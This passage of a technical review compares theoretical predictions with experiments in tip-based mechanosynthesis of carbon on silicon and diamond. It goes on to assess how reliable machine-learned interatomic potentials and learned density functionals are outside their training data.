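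Skala's developers removed molecules from the training set that matched those in GMTKN55, except the very smallest. But *Consistent GMTKN55 and molecular-crystal accuracy using minimally empirical DFT with XDM(Z) dispersion* (2026) points out that Skala's developers used GMTKN55 to check their progress while designing the functional, so it is not a fully independent test. The same paper notes that DM21, a learned functional DeepMind released in 2021, turned out to have difficulty with molecules unlike those in its training data. Skala may do better because it learned from much more data, but independent researchers have had less time to look for its failures.

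For diamond and silicon, the important step is going from molecules to crystals. *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces* (2026) addresses this problem. Such a functional needs accurate reference energies for reactions on surfaces, but not experiments on every reaction. These energies take much more computation than those for small molecules.

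### Neural wavefunctions and quantum computers

A neural network can also represent the wavefunction itself. No trial wavefunction can have a lower energy than the true ground state, so a program can improve the network by adjusting it to lower the energy. This training needs no reference data from experiments or other calculations. DeepMind's FermiNet, published in 2020, did this for molecules with up to 30 electrons, and later networks have handled around a hundred.

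These networks handle stretched bonds well because they do not depend on a single starting arrangement of electrons. But the program has to optimise the wavefunction, or at least refine one learned earlier, for each set of atomic positions, and a barrier is a small difference between two large energies. A patch of ten silicon atoms has 140 electrons. Replacing the inner electrons with an approximate potential reduces this to 40, but the tool and the capping hydrogens add more. The networks can therefore handle small models of a reaction site, but probably not a realistic piece of surface.

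Quantum computers could store a wavefunction much more compactly than ordinary computers can, because the number of quantum bits (qubits) they need grows in proportion to the number of orbitals. They would need no training data, but the calculation works only if it starts from a reasonable guess at the wavefunction. No quantum computer appears to have calculated a reaction barrier more accurately than an ordinary computer could. Current machines make too many errors, and published estimates of the number of physical qubits needed for a useful chemical calculation range from about a hundred thousand to several million.

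The standard example of a chemistry problem for quantum computers has been the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur atoms that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into ammonia. Its many unpaired electrons make it an extreme multireference case. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) reports that ordinary computers can find the energy of the usual simplified model within about 1 kcal/mol. This weakens the argument that difficult chemistry has to wait for quantum hardware. However, the model keeps the atoms fixed, and predicting a reaction would require accurate energies for many arrangements of the atoms.

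For mechanosynthesis, neural wavefunctions may be most useful for generating training data for learned functionals. The most needed examples are radicals close together and partly broken double bonds, where CCSD(T) is least reliable. A few thousand accurate energies for small clusters of carbon, silicon and germanium would probably help more than another hundred thousand for stable molecules. Experiments would still be needed to check whether the clusters behave like the surface.

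## Predictions compared with results in mechanosynthesis

Theorists designed tools for placing carbon on diamond and simulated them in some detail two decades before CBN placed carbon on silicon. CBN has published calculations alongside its experiments. Comparing the calculations with the results shows which experiments theory could have replaced.

### A germanium tool for diamond

Merkle and Freitas (2003), in *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, proposed a tool that carries two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond. The pair lies flat across the tip of two fused adamantane cages, connected to them by a supporting atom at each end. These supporting atoms would normally lie in a straight line with the triple bond, but the cages force a sharp bend, which strains the pair and makes it bond readily to a surface.

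The tool also has to release the pair. Carbon's bonds to the elements below it in the periodic table get weaker down the column, so the designer can loosen the grip by using heavier supporting atoms. Merkle and Freitas used DFT to calculate the energy needed to remove the pair from each version. They also estimated it roughly from small molecules, by doubling the energy of one bond to the pair and subtracting the energy recovered when the two supporting atoms then bond to each other.

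| Supporting atoms | Energy to remove the pair, whole tip (eV) | Estimate from bond energies (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 8.59 | 7.03 |
| Silicon | 8.79 | 7.53 |
| Germanium | 7.80 | 6.82 |
| Tin | 7.25 | 6.98 |
| Lead | 6.15 | 6.45 |

The estimate correctly shows that silicon holds the pair more tightly than carbon does, but it is about 1 eV too low for germanium and puts germanium and tin in the wrong order. Adding up bond energies is therefore a crude way to predict even the results of a fuller calculation with the same method.

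Merkle and Freitas noted that a slightly simpler method had an average error of 0.14 eV. They argued that such errors would not matter, because the tool meets the workpiece only at the chosen place and angle, which rules out most rival reactions. This is a good argument about the approach, but during withdrawal the pair is bonded to both the tool and the workpiece, and accurate positioning does not determine which bonds break. Their calculations could not address this problem because they did not include a surface.

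### Two simulations with different answers

In 2004 David Mann, working with Peng, Freitas and Merkle, simulated the tool on the bare (110) face of diamond. Bonding the pair of carbon atoms to the surface released about 3 eV, so the pair would attach readily. Withdrawing the tool and leaving the pair in place took about 5 eV, more than pulling the pair back off the surface. In the simulated withdrawals, the germanium tool left its pair behind in only one of five runs, and the silicon tool never did. One success in five runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 4% to 62%.

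Two years later, Peng and colleagues reported in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* that the germanium tool placed its pair successfully at both 80 K and 300 K, while the silicon tool worked only at 80 K. The tin tool left its pair behind, but its tip was distorted afterwards. The study modelled a surface of 200 atoms and took over 100,000 processor hours, according to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*.

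Both studies used the same type of density functional, so the disagreement probably comes from how they simulated the withdrawal. In 2006 the team moved the tool in small steps and let the atoms respond after each one. But such simulations cover only picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A tool that withdraws by 0.2 nanometres in five picoseconds moves at 40 metres per second, perhaps a billion times faster than a real microscope tip. A slower withdrawal would give heat more time to break the bonds that break most easily, which in the 2004 calculation were those between the pair and the diamond.

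The 2006 study is more useful on aiming errors, because it gives limits that an experimenter could test. A single pair could land up to 0.5 ångströms off target across the surface's troughs, or 1.0 ångström along them. Fitting a pair between two others was harder, and the limit along the trough fell to 0.3 ångströms. For a tool held with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the formula in the first section gives a thermal spread of 0.2 ångströms at room temperature. The tool would then be outside the 0.3-ångström limit about one time in seven, compared with about one time in 230 at 80 K.

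The team's earlier work suggests that a placement error could leave a stable defect. An abstract reprinted by the Nanofactory Collaboration reports that a second carbon pair placed close to the first could settle into 19 arrangements. A barrier of more than 0.5 eV separated five of these from the best one, and the team counted those five as stable defects.

Nobody has tested any of these results on diamond. The 2006 simulation is the more thorough of the two, but the first gave nearly the opposite answer, even though it involved some of the same people and the same tool design. This disagreement is a good reason not to treat either as a substitute for an experiment.

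### Which bond breaks on silicon

Zyvex Labs' patent *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture* gives the usual design rule that the carbon should bond more strongly to the surface than to the tool. CBN's germanium tool holds its carbon pair upright by a single bond, so applying the rule means comparing two bonds. The table shows CBN's calculated energies, including those for its second tool, which has carbon in place of germanium.

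| Surface and tool | Tool's bond to the pair (eV) | Silicon–carbon bond (eV) | Difference | Carbon left on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, germanium tool | 5.213 | 5.184 | 0.029 eV (0.7 kcal/mol) | 107 of 197 |
| Hydrogen-terminated, germanium tool | 5.200 | 5.139 | 0.061 eV (1.4 kcal/mol) | 184 of 197 |
| Bare, carbon tool | 5.488 | 5.184 | 0.304 eV (7.0 kcal/mol) | 0 of 163 |

On both surfaces, the germanium tool slightly violates the rule. If bond energies alone decided the outcome, the silicon–carbon bond would break practically every time and the tool would keep its carbon, because even a difference of 0.029 eV is about 80 times kT at 4 K. Instead, the tool left its carbon behind in 93% of attempts on hydrogen-terminated silicon and 54% on bare silicon, though the 54% is only weak evidence that this happens more often than not.

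The differences of 0.7 and 1.4 kcal/mol are too small to support a prediction. Cowie and colleagues calculated their values with the ωB97X-D functional. A closely related functional, ωB97X-V, had an average error of 2.4 kcal/mol on the reaction barriers in the previous section. Bond energies are a different test, but both differences are well within the expected error. CBN's two papers also give values for the tool's germanium–carbon bond that differ by 0.013 eV (0.3 kcal/mol), nearly half of the smaller difference.

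Older calculations by Merkle and Freitas gave the opposite prediction. They used small molecules in which germanium or silicon carries three hydrogens, and found the germanium–carbon bond 0.46 eV weaker than the silicon–carbon bond. The carbon should therefore stay on the silicon, as it usually did in the experiment. The disagreement between the calculations shows how much the prediction can depend on the choice of functional and of the molecules that represent the tool and the surface. The match with the experiment doesn't show that the older method was better, because the germanium in the experiment was part of a cage and the silicon was part of a crystal.

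The experimental counts also leave out any approach in which the silicon–carbon bond broke, because the tool would return to its original state and the surface would look unchanged. The operator would then try again a little deeper. The 184 successes therefore show that the germanium–carbon bond usually broke in the end, but not that it broke first every time the tool touched the surface. Cowie and colleagues conclude that this bond breaks preferentially, which is likely, but the counts do not fully establish it. A record of the force during each approach might reveal any silicon–carbon breaks that the counts missed.

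### Why bond energies are not enough

A bond energy is the total work needed to pull two atoms completely apart. When a tool pulls on several bonds in a line, the first to break is the one that can withstand the least force, and this also depends on stiffness. For the Morse potential, a standard approximation to the energy of a stretched bond, the greatest force the bond can withstand is

F = √(sD / 8)

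where D is the energy needed to break the bond and s is its stiffness. On hydrogen-terminated silicon, the calculated germanium–carbon bond is 1.2% stronger in energy than the silicon–carbon bond. If it were also more than 1.2% less stiff, it would still break first. Bonds to germanium are generally softer than similar bonds to silicon, so this is a plausible explanation of CBN's result, though a straight pull on two isolated bonds is a simplification.

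The direction of the pull matters because the silicon atom under the carbon has three bonds to its neighbours. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* gives each bond an energy of 2.18–2.59 eV, less than half that of the germanium–carbon bond. An even pull shares the load among all three. A slightly sideways pull can break them one after another, and the silicon then comes away with the tool. On bare silicon, the chance of the intended result ranged from about 40% to 60%, depending on where the operator aimed.

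When a silicon atom starts to come out of a bare surface, its neighbours can move and form new bonds, which offsets some of the energy needed to remove the atom. On the hydrogen-terminated surface, hydrogen already occupies most of the bonds that could take part. This may be why the germanium tool often removed silicon from the bare surface but almost never from the hydrogen-terminated one. Bond energies alone would not predict this difference, because the silicon atom has three bonds to the crystal in both cases.

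The depth of the approach may matter too. In the main pathway that Cowie and colleagues simulated, the carbon pair leaves the germanium before its second end bonds to silicon. In a deeper simulated approach, the second end could bond first. Two bonds would then hold the pair to the surface and one to the tool, which favours placement much more strongly than one bond to each.

### Predictions made before the experiments

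The clearest success of theory is Drexler's proposal to remove hydrogen from a surface with a tool that ends in a two-carbon radical. Merkle and Freitas cite 1991 calculations by Charles Musgrave and colleagues that supported the proposal. CBN's tool has the same reactive end, and it removed a single hydrogen atom from silicon in nearly every attempt. The theorists had diamond in mind, and hydrogen is easier to remove from silicon, but they published the design more than 30 years before the experiment.

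The choice of germanium also preceded the experiments. By 2003 Merkle and Freitas had identified it as an atom that would hold a carbon pair firmly enough to carry but loosely enough to release. CBN's tool has a different shape and works on a different material, so the experiments support the general idea but not the specific design for diamond.

Replacing germanium with carbon was a more direct test. CBN wanted a tool that would remove silicon without leaving carbon behind, and *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* reports that the team expected the stronger carbon–carbon bond to help. The new tool left no carbon in 163 attempts, so the true rate of carbon placement under these conditions is probably below about 2%. Chance could not explain such a large drop from 54%. However, the company also shortened the tool's legs, as an earlier section described, and the only record of the prediction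 is the paper that reports the result. The team also predicted only the direction of the change and had not calculated how often the tool would work.

A tin tool would test the same reasoning in the opposite direction. Merkle and Freitas calculated that tin holds carbon less tightly than germanium, so a tin tool should leave carbon on bare silicon more than 54% of the time. If CBN published a predicted rate before the experiment, the result would be much stronger evidence about the theory than another explanation of the germanium tool.

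CBN's simulated reaction pathways appear to be after-the-fact explanations. Cowie and colleagues treated the reacting atoms with DFT and the rest with a faster, less accurate method, and used the simulation to connect an image taken before the approach with one taken after it. They call the result a "proposed" mechanism, and it covers one of several ways the tool's legs might attach to the sample. The simulation is still informative, because it could have shown that the product was impossible to reach. Instead, it produced a route that runs downhill in energy once the tool's movement has supplied the necessary work.

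The pathway for extending a carbon chain is less obvious. In the simulation, the incoming pair of carbon atoms bonds to the pair already on the surface. As the tool withdraws, one end of the older pair comes loose from the silicon, and the four carbons straighten into a chain between the surface and the tool. The chain's bond to the tool's germanium then breaks, and the free end bends down to the silicon. The experiments show the starting point and what appears to be the finished chain, but not the steps between them, so a different route could have produced the same image.

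Simulated microscope images have a similar limitation. The team calculated how candidate products would look and used the closest match to help identify the real one. This is a reasonable way to identify a structure, but it means the match doesn't independently test the simulation. On bare silicon, the carbon pair on top of a silicon pair kept switching position during the scan, and the team adjusted its simulated image to allow for this.

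Theory was less successful at predicting failures. For the approach to hydrogen-terminated silicon, the calculations showed one competing reaction, in which the tool takes a hydrogen atom from the surface, but CBN had already seen that reaction in its hydrogen experiments. Most of the other failures remain unexplained.

### Large margins and close calls

These cases suggest that current methods are much better at choosing a design with a large energy margin than at predicting which outcome will occur when the energies are close. Merkle and Freitas estimated that a carbon pair left undisturbed at room temperature would stay on their lead-based tool, the one with the weakest grip, for about 10⁹⁰ seconds. If they had overestimated the energy by 1 eV, the time would be shorter by a factor of about 10¹⁷ but still far longer than the age of the universe, so no experiment is needed to show that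 heat alone will not detach the pair.

Damian Allis, now at CBN, and Drexler applied this approach to the transfer itself in 2005. Their DC10c tool, described in the Nanofactory Collaboration's bibliography, is made entirely of carbon and hydrogen. When the carbon pair leaves, the empty tip's electrons rearrange to form a stable ring instead of leaving two unpaired. They calculated that moving a pair to the intended carbon structures would release more than 38 kcal/mol on average, and estimated a failure rate of about 10⁻²⁴ per operation at room temperature. An error of 5 kcal/mol would raise that rate several thousandfold, but it would still be negligible.

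However, that failure rate covers only the balance of energy between the tool and the product. It excludes failures in which a pair bonds in the wrong place or a tool picks up stray hydrogen. The same limitation applies to CBN's carbon tool. Carbon stayed on the tool, as its larger margin predicted, but removing one silicon atom sometimes knocked another loose, which the margin did not predict.

Insisting on large margins also excludes designs that work. CBN calculated that the germanium tool has no margin on silicon, so a cautious designer working only from those bond energies would have rejected it. Yet on hydrogen-terminated silicon, the tool nearly always put the carbon where CBN wanted it.

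## Machine-learned interatomic potentials outside their training data

A machine-learned interatomic potential allows a molecular tool to be simulated for much longer than the few picoseconds of the 2006 diamond simulations. It replaces the DFT calculation at each step with a neural network trained to give the same energies and forces. *FACTO* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ByteDance, reports that the smallest version of its model can calculate the forces on 1,000 silicon atoms about 150 times a second. With steps of one femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond), that gives about 13 nanoseconds of simulated time a day. A simulated tool could then withdraw over a thousand times more slowly than in a run lasting a few picoseconds, although still far faster than a real one. But the network learns from examples, which may not include the arrangements of atoms that a positional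 reaction passes through.

### From atoms to forces

The input is a list of atoms, each with its element and position. For every atom, the program finds the neighbours within a cutoff distance, often 6 ångströms. The network converts their elements, distances and directions into a set of numbers that describes the atom's surroundings. It then updates each atom's numbers using those of its neighbours, so a second round brings in information from up to 12 ångströms away. Finally, the network assigns each atom an energy, and the program adds these up:

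E = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

The force on atom i is the rate at which the total energy falls as that atom moves:

Fᵢ = −∂E / ∂rᵢ

where rᵢ is the atom's position. DFT supplies only the total energy, so the network can divide it among the atoms in any way that fits. The division is useful because a network trained on structures with a few dozen atoms can then handle thousands.

Some models, including early versions of Orb, save computing time by predicting forces directly. Those forces may not correspond to any energy function, in which case pushing a simulated tool in and pulling it back along the same path could create energy from nothing. This would be a serious fault in a simulation of mechanosynthesis.

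Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how far its predictions are from the DFT results. Liu and colleagues use

L = w_E × mean(|ΔE| / N) + w_F × mean(|ΔF|) + w_S × mean(|ΔS|)

Here ΔE is the error in the energy of a structure with N atoms, ΔF is the error in the force on one atom, and ΔS is the error in one component of the stress, which describes how the crystal resists changes in its size and shape. The three w values weight the terms, and Liu and colleagues make them equal. A structure with 100 atoms provides one energy but 300 force components, so most of the information about what happens when atoms move comes from the forces.

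### What "universal" means

A universal potential uses one set of weights for most elements. It is called universal because of this range of elements, but it may still be inaccurate for some arrangements of their atoms. The table lists three of the main training sets.

| Training set | Size | Contents | DFT functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPtrj | 1.58 million structures | Crystals, mostly close to their lowest-energy shape | PBE |
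| OMat24 | Over 110 million calculations | Inorganic crystals, including many far from equilibrium | PBE |
| OMol25 | Over 140 million calculations | Molecules of up to 350 atoms, including some in the middle of reactions | ωB97M-V |

Even a large dataset can contain few structures of a particular material. Focassio, Freitas and Schleder (2024), in *Performance Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, found only 559 structures of pure silicon and 225 of pure germanium in MPtrj.

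Meta produced both OMat24 and OMol25. The calculations for OMol25 took billions of processor hours, according to *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025). OMol25 covers 83 elements and a variety of charges and spin states, according to the summary in *Platonic Transformers* (2025). Meta's universal model, UMA, was trained on roughly 500 million structures, including both sets. The small version has 150 million weights but uses only about 6 million at a time, according to *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026). The user chooses which kind of data UMA's predictions should match, such as crystals or molecules. Other widely used models include MACE, from a group at Cambridge, and Microsoft's MatterSim, which was trained on 17 million structures.

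Developers usually compare these models on Matbench Discovery, a public leaderboard. Its main score is weighted 50% on telling stable crystals from unstable ones, 40% on heat conduction and 10% on atomic positions (*DPA4* (2026)). Newer scores test how the models behave in simulations at realistic temperatures, and whether the energy changes sensibly as two isolated atoms approach each other. The table gives some models' ranks out of 46 in October 2026, according to Liu and colleagues.

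| Model | Crystals | Moving atoms | Pairs of atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet-OAME-MBD | 1 | 43 | 28 |
| EquiformerV3+DeNS-OAM | 4 | 24 | 43 |
| GRACE-3L-OAM-L | 5 | 9 | 17 |
| FACTO-OAM-XL | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Orb v3 | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| FACTO-OAM-S | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | 26 | 16 | 13 |

When Liu and colleagues added the three ranks, versions of their own model took the first four places. The score for moving atoms also penalises slow models, which partly explains Prophet's low rank there. Speed cannot explain why EquiformerV3 ranks fourth on crystals but 43rd on pairs of atoms. A reaction between a tool and a surface begins with two atoms approaching each other, so a high rank on crystals is a poor reason to trust a model to simulate such reactions.

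### Two kinds of error

A potential can fail to reproduce DFT, or it can reproduce DFT faithfully where DFT is wrong:

E_model − E_true = (E_model − E_DFT) + (E_DFT − E_true)

More DFT data of the same kind can reduce a potential's error relative to DFT, but not DFT's own error, which can be large for reaction barriers. Corrected PBE's average error of about 0.44 eV is nearly seven times that of ωB97M-V, so a potential that reproduced PBE perfectly would predict barriers much less accurately than one that reproduced ωB97M-V with small errors.

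*ILMlip* (2026), which introduces a family of fast universal models, gives an example of an error that comes from the training data. The OMat24 calculations omit the usual correction for weak attraction between atoms. Without it, PBE considerably underestimates the density of molten salts such as sodium chloride, and so do models trained on OMat24.

Most benchmarks measure only the first term, because they compare a model with DFT. The tests below also use DFT as the reference, except for UniFFBench, which uses laboratory measurements.

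### Forces that are too weak

The best-known fault of early universal models is that they underestimate forces. Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*. All three were trained mostly on DFT calculations that move a crystal's atoms to their resting positions, so their training data contained mainly small forces.

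Deng and colleagues took 1,000 crystals that were not in the training data, simulated each at 1,000 K, and picked ten high-energy arrangements. They plotted the models' forces against the DFT forces. An unbiased model would give a slope of 1, but for more than 90% of the crystals the slope was lower. They call this "softening", because the models' energy landscape is less steep and has lower barriers than the real one.

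The same bias affects barriers. In a test of about 470 routes by which a magnesium ion can move through a crystal, MACE-MP-0 did best, but its barriers were wrong by 0.30 eV on average, and most were too low. An error of that size changes the predicted reaction rate at room temperature by a factor of about 100,000.

Much of the softening is easy to remove. Deng and colleagues multiplied the predicted energy by a constant c, which multiplies every force by c as well:

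E_corrected = c × E_model

One high-energy arrangement of a lithium compound was enough to find c. Using this value for other arrangements of the same compound raised CHGNet's slope from 0.86 to 0.97 and reduced its average force error from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström. Fine-tuning (retraining all the weights) on ten structures reduced the error to 0.125 eV per ångström.

Newer training data have largely solved the problem for crystals. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and Fu, 2024) reports that the variety of structures in OMat24 corrects the bias, and the largest FACTO model has a slope of 0.986.

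However, most of the error did not come from softening. Multiplying by a constant reduced the force error by only about 15% for a typical crystal among the 1,000. It also changes every barrier by the same proportion, so it cannot correct a model that puts two competing reactions in the wrong order, and that order is what matters most to a designer of molecular tools.

### Surfaces

Surfaces are a natural test for models trained on the interiors of crystals. Focassio and colleagues used 1,497 surfaces of 73 pure elements and compared the models' surface energies with DFT values. The surface energy is the extra energy of a thin slab compared with the same number of atoms inside the crystal, divided by the area of its two faces:

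γ = (E_slab − n × E_bulk) / 2A

where n is the number of atoms in the slab, E_bulk is the energy per atom inside the crystal, and A is the area of one face. MACE, CHGNet and M3GNet mostly underestimated it, and carbon was among the elements with frequent large errors.

The team then fine-tuned MACE on 1,402 structures of six elements, including silicon and germanium. This took about 14 hours on one graphics processor and lowered the typical surface error for those elements from 0.35 to 0.22 joules per square metre. A MACE model trained from scratch on the same structures reached 0.21, so the earlier training on other materials did not help on average, although it did for silicon.

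An error of 0.22 joules per square metre is about 0.2 eV per surface atom on silicon's (001) face. It is larger than the usual energy difference between an element's most stable surfaces, 0.01 to 0.1 joules per square metre. None of the models, fine-tuned or not, consistently ranked those surfaces in the right order.

Later models have probably improved, since the underestimate looks like another result of softening. They still make mistakes about where molecules bind. In the results table of *UMA* (2025), Meta's models found the best position for a molecule on a catalyst surface in 66–72% of cases, even though their training included catalyst surfaces.

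### Reaction barriers

The most relevant evidence on barriers comes from a potential made specifically for diamond surfaces. In *Development and application of a machine learning potential for diamond surfaces*, Pedretti and Righi (2026) study how diamond wears when it slides against silicon nitride. They write that universal models need fine-tuning to predict surface energies and reaction barriers accurately enough under these conditions.

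Their training set has 30,423 structures. It includes clean diamond surfaces, diamond surfaces partly or fully covered with hydrogen or oxygen, melted carbon, small molecules, and diamond pressed against silicon nitride and then pulled away. They used these data to train a small model and to fine-tune a universal MACE model.

The small model has an average energy error of 2.7 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, measured on the whole dataset, including its training structures. In a system of 300 atoms, these errors could add up to 0.8 eV if they all had the same sign. Much of the error cancels in the energy difference between two similar arrangements, but how much is hard to predict, so energy barriers need separate tests.

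Pedretti and Righi tested both models on the energy barriers for splitting hydrogen, water and oxygen molecules on three diamond faces. The models usually agreed well with DFT, with differences of up to a few tenths of an electronvolt. They also calculated the energy as a silicon nitride cluster peeled a chain of carbon atoms off diamond, and the models reproduced the order in which the atoms came loose.

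This second result is encouraging for mechanosynthesis, because several bonds stretch and break under a mechanical pull. But the models only computed energies for arrangements that DFT had already found. In an independent simulation, an early error in the forces could send the atoms along a different path. The reference is also PBE with a correction for weak attraction, so the second kind of error could easily be as large as the first.

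For reactions between ordinary molecules, the newest universal models do better. *FragmentFlow* (2026) reports that UMA's transition-state energies were close enough to DFT for its own searches and took seconds instead of hours to compute. The test may not have been outside UMA's training data, since that data includes OMol25, which contains structures from existing datasets. *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) reports errors well below 1 kcal/mol for twisting molecules around a bond, but no bonds break in that process.

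Hydrogen combustion is a more demanding test, at least for models trained on crystals. Liu and colleagues simulated 128 hydrogen molecules and 64 oxygen molecules for a nanosecond. With their models, 86–90% of the gas became water, and the heat released was within about 2–5 kcal/mol of the reference. Some older MACE models also did well. These results are evidence that a model trained on crystals can learn something about radicals in a gas, although the final amount of water does not show whether each reaction barrier was right.

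### High pressure

*Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested five published models on over 7,000 crystals at each of six pressures. At 25 gigapascals (GPa), about 250,000 times atmospheric pressure, all five had errors of 56–68 meV per atom. At 150 GPa, the errors ranged from 381 to 4,976 meV per atom.

Accuracy at normal pressure was a poor predictor of which models would fail at high pressure. At normal pressure, TensorNet was the most accurate of the four models trained on the same small dataset, but at 150 GPa it was the least accurate of all five. MACE-MATPES-0 ranked only third, although it was trained on about 100 times as much data as the others.

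The models also failed in different ways. TensorNet's crystals shrank far too much, with an average volume error of 31%. MACE-MATPES-0 predicted the volume to within 4%, but its energy was off by about 1.7 eV per atom, so a researcher who looked only at the crystal structure would have seen little wrong.

Training on high-pressure data fixed most of this. Tuga-FF, a model that De Breuck and colleagues trained partly on compressed crystals, had an error of 21 meV per atom at 150 GPa. Adding these and other unusual structures to the training data did not make it less accurate at normal pressure. *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure* (2025) had earlier reported that the errors of MatterSim and another model grew less with pressure after fine-tuning on high-pressure data.

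Pressure matters for positional chemistry because a tool concentrates its force on very few atoms. One nanonewton on the area of a single diamond surface atom is a pressure of about 16 GPa. These tests squeezed whole crystals from every side, but a tool pushes or pulls in one direction at one spot, so a model could pass them and still make wrong predictions for atoms under a tool.

### Comparison with laboratory measurements

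In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) compared universal potentials with measurements of about 1,500 minerals. They simulated each mineral for 50 picoseconds at its measured temperature and pressure. CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85% of the minerals, because the simulation broke down or gave an error above 100%. Orb and MatterSim completed every simulation.

The team considers a density error of 2–3% acceptable. The more stable models were usually within 10%, but none met this standard. More training data made the simulations stable but not accurate enough. UMA and a MACE model trained on OMat24 completed all their simulations, but their density errors averaged 5.3% and 6.9%.

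DFT's own errors explain only part of the gap. For ten minerals, Mannan and colleagues also looked up the DFT densities, which were wrong by 2.5% on average, compared with 5.2% for the models. The sample is small, but it suggests that the models add a good deal of error of their own.

UMA did much worse on stiffness, with an average error of 77% in the shear modulus, which measures resistance to a sideways push. Part of this error may come from how the test was run. The team deformed each crystal by at most one part in 10,000 and stopped adjusting the atoms once every force was below 0.05 eV per ångström. Stretching a strong bond by that fraction produces a force several times smaller than this limit, so the atoms may not have moved as they would in a real crystal. In Meta's comparison with DFT, UMA's average shear-modulus error was only about 9 GPa. The density results are therefore more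 reliable evidence than the stiffness results.

### A carbon radical approaching a bare site

Suppose CBN's germanium tool, with its two-carbon radical exposed, approaches hydrogen-terminated diamond at a site where one hydrogen is missing. The table compares each stage with the closest examples likely to be in OMol25 and in Pedretti and Righi's dataset.

| Stage | Arrangement | Closest training examples |
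|---|---|---|
| Far apart | A radical tool and a surface with one open bond | Reactive molecules, and diamond half covered with hydrogen |
| 3–4 Å apart | Two unpaired electrons begin to interact across a gap | Probably none with a tool and a surface together |
| About 2 Å apart | A half-formed carbon–carbon bond | Melted carbon, with different atoms around the bond |
| Bonded | The carbon pair joins the tool to the surface | Ordinary molecules with a triple bond |
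| Withdrawal | Several bonds in a line stretch at once | Diamond pulled from silicon nitride, without germanium |
| Release | Carbon stands on the surface with a free end, and the tool has a germanium radical | Probably none together |

The bonded stage is the easiest to predict because all the atoms are near their resting positions. A model could predict the energy of this stage accurately and still be wrong about how the atoms reached those positions or what happens next.

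The second stage is difficult because atomic positions and elements do not fully determine the energy. The two unpaired electrons can form a bond if their spins are opposite, but if their spins are the same, the tool and surface repel each other at short range. A potential with no input for spin gives the same energy in both cases. Models trained on OMol25 can distinguish spin states, but most of their training data covers separate molecules.

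Training data are likely to lack structures from a tool's withdrawal because researchers often collect them by heating a material in a simulation. The chance of reaching an arrangement with extra energy E is roughly proportional to exp(−E/kT). For a stretched bond 3 eV above its resting state, this factor is about 10⁻¹⁵ at 1,000 K. At 7,000 K, the highest temperature that Pedretti and Righi used for carbon, it is about 1 in 150. Very hot simulations therefore include broken bonds, but mostly in disordered carbon, whereas a tool stretches particular bonds while the rest of the crystal stays cold and regular.

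A softened model would probably make the bonds too easy to break. If it weakened them all equally, the right bond might still break first, but the errors are unlikely to be equal with germanium on one side and diamond on the other. CBN's germanium tool had a margin of 0.06 eV or less on silicon, which is smaller than some of the barrier errors in Pedretti and Righi's specialised model.

Researchers could fill many of these gaps with new calculations. Combining twenty heights, ten sideways positions, five tilts and two spin states would give 2,000 arrangements, far fewer than the 30,423 in Pedretti and Righi's set. A model trained on these calculations would learn DFT's description of the reaction, including any errors in DFT's treatment of the stretched bonds and nearby radicals.

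### Ensembles and active learning

Researchers can look for unreliable predictions by training several models on the same data from different random starting weights. If M models predict energies E₁ to E_M with an average of Ē, their spread is

σ = √[ Σ (E_m − Ē)² / M ]

The models in a committee tend to make similar predictions where they have many training examples and different ones where they have few. A committee is mainly useful for showing where its predictions differ. Averaging them improves accuracy only slightly. In *ILMlip*, a committee of five raised the score for identifying stable crystals from 0.841 to 0.850 but required five times as much computation.

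*A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (2026) describes a warning method that needs only one model. The method uses the network's internal description of an atom's surroundings to grade how far they are from the training data.

Active learning uses warnings like these to choose new calculations:

1. Train a potential on the available DFT data.
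2. Run a simulation with it and stop when the uncertainty becomes too large.
3. Calculate the uncertain arrangements with DFT.
4. Add the results to the training data, retrain, and run the simulation again.

Pedretti and Righi built their dataset in this iterative way, starting with separate materials and then combining them. Fine-tuning a universal model can shorten the process. In *Machine Learning-Assisted Discovery of Carbon-Related Defect Formation Mechanisms in Diamond*, Huang, Fivecoat and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one on a small set of DFT calculations to model missing and extra carbon atoms in diamond. They then used it with DFT to work out how pairs of these defects form.

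The first model also influences which structures enter the new dataset. If it underestimates forces, its simulations may include arrangements that are unlikely in the real material and miss important ones. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares two ways of generating structures for liquids. In one, the original universal model generates them all. In the other, each newly fine-tuned model generates the next batch, so later rounds can correct errors in the first model's sampling.

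### How confident errors escape

An ensemble measures disagreement, so it cannot detect an error that all its members share. Suppose five models predict a barrier of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 eV, while DFT gives 0.80 eV. The standard deviation of the predictions is only 0.014 eV, but all five are about 0.3 eV too low. This is a realistic concern because three models with different designs all tended to underestimate the barriers in Deng's results. Predictions of how small molecules bind to proteins can also agree closely and be wrong.

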